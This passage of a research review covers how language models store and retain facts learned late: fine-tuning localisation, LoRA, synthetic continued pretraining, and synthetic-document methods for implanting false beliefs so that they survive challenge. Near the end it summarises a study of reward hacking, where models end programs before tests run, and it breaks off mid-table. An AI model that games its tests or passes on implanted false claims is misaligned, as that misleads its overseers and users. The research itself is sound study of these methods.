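The researchers also trained Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, with five rewrites of each. Together, the same two places still recovered nearly all of the performance, but each recovered less alone than before. Each also recovered less alone when the researchers trained on the invented films at a tenth of the learning rate and mixed in other text. How well one place works without the other therefore seems to depend on the training.

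These results locate a fact within the prompt, but they don't narrow it down to a small set of weights, because grafting at a single token brings in the fine-tuned weights of every layer.

### Early and late copies of the same fact

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, looked at which layers store a new fact. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B on invented facts and tested whether it could combine them with facts it already knew. There were two kinds of test:

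- **New fact first.** After learning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the model has to say which language people speak in John Doe's city.
- **New fact second.** After learning that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, the model has to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

The researchers repeated the training with either the first 24 layers or the last 8 frozen. They then ranked the possible answers by probability. The table gives the average rank of the correct answer, where 0 is best:

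| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | New fact first: the fact itself | New fact first: conclusion | New fact second: the fact itself | New fact second: conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model learned the fact perfectly in either set of layers, so a plain recall test would show no difference. But where the fact was stored determined how the model could use it. To answer the first kind of question, the model needs "Tokyo" early enough for later layers to look up the language. To answer the second, it first has to work out that the temple is in Tokyo, so the link from Tokyo to its mayor has to be in later layers.

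Freezing layers forces the model to store a fact elsewhere, so these results show only where it can store one. To find where unrestricted training stores facts, Feng and colleagues estimated how much each component's weight change would help if it were the only one added to the original model. For the first kind of question, the most useful changes were in early and middle MLPs at the person's name. For the second, they were in late MLPs at the last token, and some late attention heads also helped. Unrestricted fine-tuning therefore seems to store a fact in both early and late layers. The researchers conclude that editing should change a fact everywhere it is stored, which an edit to one layer cannot do.

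### What new facts take from pretraining

Using a new fact also depends on parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. To answer the question about John Doe's language, the model must recognize his name and get from "Tokyo" to "Japanese", and it learned to do both in pretraining. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model learns to use stored facts in this way when it reads about the consequences of facts it already knows.

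They tested this with made-up verbs. They paired each city with an animal, so if Tokyo's animal was the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on both kinds of statement and then taught them "dax" facts about new people. Models that had seen all the "wug" statements before the "dax" statements were much worse at working out which animal went with each new person. These models had learned every training statement, so the order of training affected only how well they could use new facts.

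The researchers also isolated the weight changes from training a model on the "wug" statements after the "dax" ones, and added them to another copy of the model that had learned different "dax" facts. In that copy, the average rank of the correct animal improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control that used the changes from training on "wug" statements alone, the rank was 8.38. The first set of changes must therefore contain a general way of getting from a city to its animal, although the model had also memorized some of the original answers.

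Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested whether how a model stores pretraining facts affects what it learns later. They took a familiar relation, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, so every place in Europe might get "crab" and every place in Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned all the weights of a model on the labels for some places, without mentioning continents, and then asked about places they had left out. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can give the right label for Munich only if it uses what the two cities have in common.

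Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier to predict a place's continent from the model's vector for its name. They trained such classifiers for 70 relations in 11 models with 2 billion to 27 billion weights. The more accurate the classifier was for a relation, the better the model later did on the places it had not seen, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. The correlation was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, the number of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects appeared in a large pretraining corpus.

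The model's recall of the original facts was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74. Mehri and Schütze therefore distinguish active facts, which support new learning, from inert facts, which a model can state but not build on.

The models' mistakes followed the same pattern. When a model gave a wrong label, the researchers converted that label back to its original answer. This answer was among the classifier's top three in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. It was among the pretrained model's top three in 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

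In relations that generalize well, the model has probably linked each label to a continent instead of storing a separate fact for every city. If so, the new facts share some of their storage with pretraining facts. The experiment does not show whether this makes the new facts last longer. Further training that leaves the shared structure intact might also preserve the new facts, but an isolated fact, such as an invented person's birthday, has no such structure.

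### New directions in LoRA weights

LoRA changes many layers, but within each matrix it can add only as many independent directions as its rank allows. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* examines the result with singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into simple components. Each component responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output, and its singular value gives its strength. An **intruder dimension** is a component of the fine-tuned matrix whose direction is unlike that of any component in the original:

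largest cosine similarity to any original direction < ε

where ε is a threshold chosen by the researchers.

LoRA produced intruder dimensions among the ten strongest components, while full fine-tuning almost never did, even when both did equally well on the new task. In LLaMA2-7B, they appeared at ranks up to at least 256 but were absent at rank 2,048 after training on mathematics, so the small number of available directions seems to be part of the cause.

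To see whether these components caused forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting, measured as loss on pretraining text, and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening original components of similar strength made forgetting worse. The intruders' strength therefore harmed old knowledge and was largely unnecessary for the new task.

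The damage can build up over successive tasks. The researchers trained RoBERTa, an older language model, on six tasks in turn and merged each LoRA addition into the weights before starting the next task. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning after a single task, but in this experiment it forgot earlier tasks faster, especially at low ranks. O'Neill and colleagues merged their LoRA additions in the same way, so intruder dimensions may have contributed to the general damage they saw. But the evidence about intruder dimensions comes from tasks such as mathematics and text classification, and does not show how long an individual new fact lasts.

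### Traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

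They then converted the average differences into the words they most resembled. For a model trained on false claims about baking, these included "culinary". Depending on the model and the kind of training, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant. The researchers also gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to identify what each model had learned. When allowed up to five questions to each model, it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

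This trace mostly reflects the subject of the fine-tuning documents, so finding it does not locate a particular fact, such as a false oven temperature. Minder and colleagues think it is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always making text about baking more likely. When they removed the trace, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them, Qwen and Llama, got better at predicting ordinary text. The test was inconclusive for Gemma, whose activations had changed more generally.

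Mixing in ordinary text weakened the trace considerably. Adding 4,000 pretraining texts to 40,000 synthetic documents clearly reduced it, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. However, the models also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was largest for a small Llama model, whose trace fell to the baseline with the first 4,000 texts.

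Training on varied conversations left little or no trace, so fine-tuning after pretraining does not always have this effect. The narrowness of the data explains the effect better than the timing of the training. The researchers did not test how long the new facts lasted, and they mixed in ordinary text while the model learned them, whereas Chen and colleagues did so afterwards.

### Are late-learned facts more concentrated?

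The evidence so far doesn't support a general rule that late-learned facts are concentrated and pretraining facts spread out. A fact can be concentrated in a few layers, or in a few directions within each layer, and different methods restrict different things:

| Method | Layers it changes | Directions within each matrix |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | One, by design | One per edit, by design |
| LoRA | Usually many | Few at low rank, by design |
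| Full fine-tuning | All, with useful changes for new facts in both early and late layers | No limit, and almost no new dominant directions |

The last row combines Feng and colleagues' experiment on facts with the comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning on other tasks. No experiment has measured both properties for the same set of facts.

Pretraining facts are not evenly spread either. In causal tracing, restoring one vector recovered almost half of the probability lost to the noise. But tracing finds where information appears as the model reads a prompt, and a vector at layer 15 contains contributions from every earlier layer, so the result cannot show how many weights store a fact. Nief and colleagues could use weight changes only because they had a copy of the model from before it learned the facts, which researchers rarely have for pretraining facts.

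Chang and colleagues' method of inserting invented facts into pretraining could provide a fair comparison of the two kinds of fact. Researchers could continue pretraining from one checkpoint twice, once with the inserted facts and once without, and graft weights from one model into the other. They could then teach the same facts to a finished model by fine-tuning and repeat the test.

Even if late-learned facts are more concentrated, that would not explain why they fade. MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers, yet its edits were among the least durable in most of Wen and Zhang's tests on GPT-2 XL. To test the effect of concentration directly, researchers could teach copies of a model the same facts to the same accuracy, vary only how many layers can change, and then compare retention after identical further training.

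## Continued pretraining on large synthetic corpora

A developer who wants a model to learn a company's manuals or last month's news usually has only a few documents, which state each fact once or twice. Pretraining data mentions a well-known fact hundreds or thousands of times. To compensate, synthetic continued pretraining uses a language model to rewrite the documents into a corpus hundreds or thousands of times larger, then trains the target model on that corpus. Slocum and colleagues used similar synthetic documents to implant false claims, but most of this research aims to add true ones.

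### How EntiGraph expands a small corpus

Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* with a method called EntiGraph. They started with 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, totaling 1.3 million tokens. To see what a model had learned, they asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about these texts closed-book (without access to the texts). GPT-4 answered 51.3% correctly closed-book and 86.1% with the text in its prompt, so the material was obscure enough to test new knowledge.

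EntiGraph first has GPT-4 Turbo list the entities in a document, such as people, objects and concepts. The model then receives the document again with two or three of those entities and describes how they are related. For an article about American dentistry, one such pair is fluoride and enamel. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of entities, so 30 entities form 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets. Each combination gives the model a different topic, whereas a request to rephrase the article is the same every time. EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every source token.

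The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on this corpus for two epochs. For replay, they drew about 10% of the batches from RedPajama, an open collection of ordinary pretraining text. Closed-book accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents alone lowered it to 38.2%.

Plain rephrasing, which reused three prompts, improved accuracy more slowly than EntiGraph. Yang and colleagues stopped the rephrasing at 38 million tokens, where EntiGraph was already clearly ahead, so they did not compare the two methods at the full corpus size.

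GPT-4 Turbo might have added knowledge of its own to the synthetic text. To check, the researchers had the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 334 million tokens instead. Accuracy was lower throughout but grew at the same rate, so most of the benefit must come from rearranging the source material.

### Why the gains slow down

EntiGraph's accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, so each doubling of the corpus added about the same number of points. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the documents directly state links between some pairs of entities. Each round of data generation picks two entities at random and looks for the shortest chain of stated links between them. It then teaches the language model a direct link from the first entity to every other entity in the chain. If the documents link A to B and B to C, one round can add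 the link from A to C.

Suppose a particular link has a probability q of coming up in any one round. The chance that the model has learned it after t rounds is

1 − (1 − q)^t

If q is 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 rounds, 87% after 200 and 95% after 300. Links that are part of many chains come up often and others rarely. If q is 0.1%, it takes 1,000 rounds to reach 63%. Adding up all the links gives

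accuracy ≈ p + C · [1 − Σ μₖ (1 − aₖ)^t]

Here p is the share of links that the documents state directly, C is the share that the procedure can eventually add, and μₖ is the fraction of those added links with probability aₖ per round. Accuracy rises quickly while the model learns the common links, then more slowly when mostly rare ones remain. It levels off once the model has learned every link that the documents imply. The formula fits the measured curve closely, but it has several adjustable parameters, and the measurements end before any plateau.

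The simplified model also assumes that a language model learns a link from a single exposure and never forgets it. Chang and colleagues' measurements contradict both assumptions, so the formula can describe how much a language model learns during training but not how long the knowledge lasts.

### Letting the model choose how to study

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, have the writing model generate its own strategies for studying each document, such as putting events on a timeline or relating a new concept to a familiar one. The model then writes a text that follows each strategy. In a task-specific version, it also generates questions it might face, for example in a trivia competition.

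The researchers produced roughly 4 billion words with each method and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. One test, SimpleWikiQA, asks about obscure facts from Wikipedia. The other, FinanceBench, uses companies' financial filings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
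| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

On SimpleWikiQA, the trained model did as well without the document as the original model did with it. On FinanceBench, where many questions require calculation or other reasoning, the trained model still did far worse than the original model did with the document.

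The SimpleWikiQA result may overstate how well the method teaches new facts. Llama had almost certainly read these Wikipedia articles during pretraining, so some of the answers may have been latent knowledge, which Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found much easier to teach. The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't measure how much the model retained at the end of training.

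### Teaching more documents at once

When Lin and colleagues used 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, still less than 2% of the whole encyclopedia, accuracy on the original factual questions dropped substantially. To counter this, they raised the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0003 and mixed in much more ordinary pretraining text.

They then ran a series of experiments that each included the equivalent of 5,000 training steps on the target documents, adding more of the other text each time. The shortest run had 6,250 steps and the longest had 200,000, of which the target documents made up only 2.5%. Accuracy on the target questions was lower in the middle of the series but recovered in the longest runs.

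In the longest run, the model learned the target facts even though only one-fortieth of its training was on the target documents. This is encouraging for retention, but those documents kept appearing until the end, so the experiment does not show what happens once exposure stops. The recovery from low scores in the middle of the series is unexplained. A general loss of ability seems an unlikely cause of those low scores, because the models still gave sensible wrong answers, such as naming Geoffrey Hinton as the winner of an award in the wrong year.

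The researchers also applied Active Reading to all of Wikipedia, producing 1 trillion synthetic tokens. They mixed these with an equal amount of pretraining text and trained an 8-billion-weight model, WikiExpert, on the mixture for four epochs. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, the larger test from which SimpleWikiQA comes, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights scored 17.1%. WikiExpert trained on 8 trillion tokens, more than were used in all of Olmo 3's pretraining, so it is debatable whether its new facts count as late-learned.

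### Newer methods

By 2026, several methods matched or beat retrieval, in which a system searches the documents and puts relevant passages in the prompt. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found that four earlier ways of generating text, including EntiGraph and Active Reading, stopped improving before they matched retrieval. Their own method combined equal amounts of question-and-answer pairs and Active Reading documents, with each document focused on a particular question. After training on 700 million synthetic tokens, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 68.2% of the QuALITY questions correctly, compared with 65.3% for retrieval. Across two models and three sets of documents, the method beat retrieval in five of six cases.

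Only part of that improvement comes from new facts. A model trained on the QuALITY documents and questions about unrelated medical records still did better than one trained on the documents alone, so the questions must have partly taught it how to recall and explain an answer. The model used for retrieval had no such practice, which gave the trained model an advantage. Retrieval with the trained model reached 69.7%, so the two approaches can work together.

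In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method with seven fixed prompts for generating text such as key concepts, case studies or a discussion between two readers. Their smallest source was 200 Wikipedia passages, which they expanded about 4,000-fold to 120 million tokens. Qwen2.5-7B generated the text and was then trained on it. Its accuracy on questions about the passages rose from 31.3% to 91.3%, nearly matching the 91.4% it achieved with the passages in its prompt.

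Plain rephrasing reached 86.9% in the same test, so the amount of text mattered more there than the choice of method. Differences on QuALITY were also small. Using EntiGraph's published corpus and training code, Tang and colleagues got 54.5% instead of the original 56.2%. Their own method beat EntiGraph by 1.4 and 2.1 points in two matched comparisons, about as much as EntiGraph's score varied between research groups. Active Reading scored 51.8%, slightly below simple question-and-answer pairs, although it had done much better than such pairs in Lin and colleagues' tests. No method is clearly best for every kind of document and every model used to write the synthetic text.

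Other researchers change the training itself. *KItCAT* (2026) describes a method that corrupts part of the input text during training and matches ordinary training on five to nine times as much synthetic data. The models in *It's All Training* (2026) trained from the start on almost 80 billion synthetic tokens written from 58,000 Wikipedia articles. They had no separate fine-tuning stage, so none of their facts were learned late, and they recalled the articles' facts better than comparable open models.

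### What the extra text costs

Larger models need less synthetic text. Han and colleagues estimated how many synthetic tokens per source token four Qwen3 models would need to match retrieval on QuALITY. They also give a formula for the computing operations involved:

operations ≈ 2MD + 6ND

M is the number of weights in the model that writes the text, N the number in the model that learns from it, and D the number of synthetic tokens. The QuALITY documents have about 1.6 million tokens by Han and colleagues' count, and the writing model had 70 billion weights. The table gives the resulting costs, with computing time for a single H100, a data-center chip, running at its maximum rated speed:

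| Weights in the learning model | Synthetic tokens per source token | Total synthetic tokens | Ideal H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 102 | 162 million | 5 |
| 8 billion | 142 | 226 million | 6 |
| 4 billion | 177 | 281 million | 6 |
| 1.7 billion | 813 | 1.3 billion | 27 |

At 142 synthetic tokens per source token, a 6,000-token story becomes about 850,000 tokens of training text. Teaching the smallest model takes about five times as much computation as teaching the largest, because most of the computation goes into generating the text. For the smallest model, generating a token takes 140 billion operations, while training on it takes only about 10 billion. The totals are extrapolations, since the researchers used at most 88 million synthetic tokens when comparing model sizes.

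Actual compute use is much higher. The table counts one pass through the data, while Han and colleagues made two, and chips run far below their rated speed in real training. According to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), an earlier version of the EntiGraph paper, two passes through the 455 million tokens took about 41 hours on eight H100s, or roughly 330 chip-hours for training alone, compared with about 6 by the formula.

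The type of text also affects the price. Generating 28 million tokens of question-and-answer pairs with GPT-4 Turbo cost over $5,000, because each request included a whole article but produced only short questions and answers. The open model that Tang and colleagues used for QuALITY costs about one fiftieth as much per token.

### What replay protects

Replay during this kind of training mainly protects what the model knew before. Yang and colleagues and Han and colleagues both used about 10% general web text for replay. Lin and colleagues found that replay was not strictly necessary in their smaller experiments, where accuracy on SimpleWikiQA was a couple of points higher without it. Replay became important when they raised the learning rate, because the higher rate damaged earlier abilities.

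Even a large amount of replay does not preserve every skill. Half of WikiExpert's training data was ordinary pretraining text, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 54.4% to 48.6% and its score on a programming test fell from 48.0% to 39.4%. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell by about three points, and its scores on seven other tests changed by less than 1.5 points. General web text may contain too little mathematics and code to maintain those skills.

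Replay can also help a model learn the new material. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) kept the total number of training steps constant and moved some of the general text into the final stage, alongside the target data. To reach the same loss without replay, a model would have needed 1.87 times as much target data for following instructions, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. The experiment tested broad skills, so the benefit for individual facts could differ.

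Training an assistant on facts can also change how it responds to users. *InstructReplay* (2026) therefore replays an assistant's side of conversations instead of web text. According to its review of earlier research, forgetting after fine-tuning often reflects such a change in behavior rather than a lost ability. Developers who don't have a model's original training data must create the replay material themselves.

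None of this protects the new facts once training on the synthetic corpus ends. To protect them, a developer would have to include some of the synthetic documents in the next round of training. General text might also help, as it did when Chen and colleagues mixed it into later training.

### Whether the new facts last

The scores for these methods measure how well a model recalls facts during or just after training on them. They are strong evidence that a large synthetic corpus can make facts learned late usable, but they provide little evidence about how long the model retains them.

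Yang and colleagues turned their EntiGraph model into an assistant by training it further on 250 million tokens of conversations. It could then summarize the QuALITY articles given only their titles and authors. When the researchers asked for longer summaries, it included more of each article's main points with only a small increase in false claims. A model trained on the original documents and then the same conversations mostly added false claims. The EntiGraph model had kept a good deal of usable knowledge, but the researchers give no scores on the 4,609 questions from before and after this stage, so the amount it forgot is unknown. Conversations may also be a fairly mild test, since Chen and colleagues saw more forgetting, on average, after training on other facts.

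If EntiGraph's text covered the source evenly, two epochs would present each piece of information about 700 times, or about once every 44 steps. On Chang and colleagues' account, that is frequent enough for the gains from each exposure to build up. But exposure to the new facts stops when the synthetic training ends, whereas common pretraining facts will probably appear again in any general text used later, so a late-learned fact could start out as strong as a pretraining fact and still fade sooner.

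Few researchers have trained a model on new facts, trained it further and then tested it again. The clearest experiment, by O'Neill and colleagues, used about two dozen examples per fact instead of a large corpus. Han and colleagues leave a fuller study of forgetting to future work.

Researchers could run the missing test without generating new text, because the EntiGraph corpus and the trained model are public. They could train the model further on unrelated documents, repeat the QuALITY questions at intervals, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop on questions about pretraining facts that the model answered equally well at the start. They could also repeat the test with models trained on smaller samples of the synthetic text to find out how much corpus size affects retention.

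## How deeply models hold implanted facts that contradict what they knew

EntiGraph and similar methods mostly add facts that don't contradict what the model already learned. Correcting a model is harder because it has already learned a different answer, and editing a few layers often leaves that answer recoverable. Slocum and colleagues tested whether training on tens of thousands of synthetic documents replaces a fact more thoroughly. They mostly used false claims, so that if a model treated one as true, it had usually learned it from the new training.

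Researchers measure **belief depth**, meaning how closely an implanted claim behaves like a fact learned in pretraining. A model that holds a claim deeply applies it in indirectly related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and has internal activations for it that resemble those for true statements. "Belief" here is shorthand for these measurements.

### Building a world in which the claim is true

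Synthetic document fine-tuning starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences. The detail settles questions that a bare claim would leave open, such as whether a year would still have the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. A language model then lists types of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, comes up with specific ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them once.

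For each claim, the researchers generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of around $80. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture using LoRA. Each synthetic document began with a fixed marker, which the model did not have to predict. Without the marker and the web text, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in answers on other topics.

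They chose 24 claims in four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Claims | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 | Reports of a recent event in the training data |
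| After the cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Nothing in the training data |

The cutoff is the date at which the model's training data ends, so claims about later events have no earlier fact to displace. The unmodified model also often favored the false version of these events, because the real ones were surprising. Therefore, only the other three classes test whether a new fact can replace an old one.

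The researchers compared document training with two alternatives, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and used the most effective set. For AlphaEdit, they split the description of the false world into single-sentence claims and edited each one into the weights.

### Using a claim indirectly

Both document training and prompting led the model to apply most of the claims in related tasks, while AlphaEdit largely failed to do so. In one test, the model had to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot their ovens run. A model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars. The training documents were all in English, but the model accepted the claims just as often when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

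The scores count only answers that a judging model classified as clearly favoring one version. AlphaEdit was also at a disadvantage because it links one subject to one object, and many of these claims need more context. Applying it to more rewordings of each sentence did not consistently help. The result is good evidence that AlphaEdit cannot implant a complicated story, but weaker evidence about how well it makes the one-word replacements it was designed for.

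Prompting also succeeded on this test. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the original fact was still in the model while it reasoned from the false one. The test therefore shows that a model can apply a new claim indirectly, but not that the claim has replaced what the model knew.

### Holding a claim under pressure

Training on documents and prompting differed much more clearly when the models were challenged. When Slocum and colleagues warned the models that they had recently learned something false, models trained on documents changed their answers only slightly, while prompted models often went back to the truth.

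Kansas voters actually rejected the amendment in the table. When asked to find the error in a passage saying it had passed, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it. The document-trained model instead questioned whether courts were still blocking the resulting abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. It kept to this answer throughout the debate with another model, citing details from its training documents. Across the claims, document-trained models usually kept their answers in such debates, while prompted models often abandoned theirs.

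Models held egregious claims less firmly. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it, so the original law must still have been available to the model. In another test, the researchers showed models full descriptions of both the true and the false world and asked which was real. Models seldom accepted egregious claims in this test, whether the claims came from document training or prompting.

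Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of cases. However, only two of the six claims were egregious: that cakes bake at 450 °F and that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment. Both are much easier to accept than some other egregious claims, such as that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places. Long reasoning might change the model's answers more often on claims like that.

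Outside evidence was more effective than argument at dislodging implanted claims. When a simulated web search returned the description of the true world, document-trained models often abandoned the implanted claim. But the unmodified model was also easily swayed by a search result that supported the false version. The two effects were about equally large for most classes of claim, so the implanted claims weren't unusually vulnerable to search results. Authoritative text in the context strongly influences models, even when it contradicts a pretraining fact.

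### What probes detect

A truth probe is a simple classifier trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 true and false statements about ordinary topics, then applied it to the implanted claims and the facts they contradicted. They explain that if the probe labels the false claim true and the real fact false, that result suggests the model has no hidden record of which is correct.

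After both document training and prompting, the probe usually made this mistake, except on the most egregious claims. But prompted models gave up the same claims under pressure, so the probe cannot distinguish firmly held claims from temporarily adopted ones.

The researchers therefore designed a harder test, which they call adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. Because the probe's training data included true implanted facts, it could not succeed just by recognizing facts from synthetic documents.

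This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, including the egregious and subtle claims, even though models often defended the subtle ones as if they were true. It missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The claims it missed were indistinguishable from true statements, at least to a linear probe.

The probe can tell implanted claims apart, but this does not prove that the model disbelieves them. The researchers found that the probe was responding to features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how ordinary something is. The synthetic documents also used words expressing surprise much more often than web text did, so the probe may partly detect their style. This experiment left out the web documents and implanted 40 facts at once, so its results may not apply exactly to the larger models, which were each implanted with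 a single claim.

### How the earlier fact limits the new one

The four classes are rough, so the researchers also measured how plausible each claim was to the model before training. They gave it multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option and used the probability it assigned to the false one:

plausibility = average of ln[P(false) / (P(false) + P(true))]

In most tests, this measure explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well claims took hold. Asking the model to rate plausibility from 1 to 10 worked less well.

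The correlation supports the idea that a strong earlier fact makes a new one shallower, but it probably overstates the effect. The researchers compared plausibility with acceptance after training, not with the increase in acceptance, so a claim the model already tended to accept would score well on both even if training did nothing. Plausibility also differs from how often a fact appears in text, which is the property that makes facts harder to edit. Few texts state that bees cannot break the sound barrier, but the claim that they can conflicts with much of what a model has learned about insects and speed.

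Experiments that varied the training documents suggest that a model needs both more text and more varied text to accept something that conflicts with its existing knowledge. Models usually began to accept claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. By 10,000, acceptance of subtle claims and of claims about events before the cutoff was high under direct questioning, while acceptance of egregious claims kept rising with more documents. In another comparison, the researchers kept the number of training steps the same but used only 2,000 different documents, repeated about 20 times. This did not reduce acceptance of the more plausible claims, but acceptance of the claim about the "ignore below" comment fell from 80% to 50%.

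With the total kept at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of documents hardly changed models' answers to direct questions but greatly improved their indirect use of the implanted facts. Paraphrases of a single description were the least effective. These results agree with the other evidence on varied wording.

The documents' consistency mattered more than their realism. Models accepted the false facts more readily when the researchers revised a set of poor documents to agree with the description of the false world and state its claims more directly. Making the documents look more authentic had much less effect, and replacing invented experts and institutions with well-known ones made no difference.

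Even a warning at the top of every document that its contents were false weakened only the egregious claims. This makes sense, since the loss rewards a model for predicting the text whether or not its source is reliable. Implantation did fail completely when the researchers trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claim was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model did not accept the claim. They suggest that the model had learned to play a role instead of changing its usual answers.

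### Training a model to accept claims from its prompt

Document training has to be repeated for every new set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model to accept any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, putting the relevant claim in the marked part before each document. They then tested the model with claims that were not in its training documents.

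A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. On some indirect tasks, the trained model did almost as well as models trained separately on documents about each claim.

The trained model held to the claims less well when challenged. The researchers asked it about a claim, told it that reliable sources disagreed, and then told it to correct itself. It still asserted the claim at the end of 47% of these conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Further training that rewarded the model for using claims without mentioning the prompt raised the rate to 55%. Training on each claim separately produced more resistance to correction than either of these methods.

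A false claim can look true in a model's activations and still be easy to argue away. Sutradhar and Roger used a method called the Jacobian lens to translate activations in the middle layers into words, then counted how many of the top ten meant something like "false" or "wrong". Just after a false claim in the marked space, the original model averaged 0.53 such words, while the specially trained model averaged 0.01, the same as for a true claim. Yet the trained model held on to the false claims in less than half of the conversations. Before the additional reward training, the word count also had almost no correlation (0.03) with which claims survived.

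Sutradhar and Roger also found that implanting claims one at a time made models more likely to say that invented things were real. They trained 25 models on 10,000 documents each, with a different false claim for each model. When the models were asked whether invented names such as the "Ondari River" were real, the average probability of "real" was 34%, up from 0.8% in the original model. It was 12% for the model that took claims from its prompt. For real things, the trained models' average stayed at about 95%. Some of the apparent depth of an implanted claim may therefore come from a greater willingness to accept unfamiliar claims in general.

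### Belief depth and later training

None of these tests shows whether an implanted claim would survive further training on other material. One experiment did continue training a model after implanting an idea, and the result was unexpected.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded, such as by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this can also start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling a model that reward hacking is acceptable while it is learning to reward hack can prevent this wider misbehavior, and they wanted to know whether implanting the same idea beforehand would also work.

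They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as helpful to developers. The documents totaled roughly 200 million tokens, ten times as much synthetic text as Slocum and colleagues used for each claim. The trained model endorsed the idea far more often than the original model did in tests of direct questioning, indirect use and debate.

Next, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. The models learned to cheat almost every time. Jose and Stastny scored misbehavior from 0 to 1, averaged over a range of tests. The scores here leave out one test on which the documents alone had caused a large increase:

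| | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic documents | 0.265 | 0.298 |
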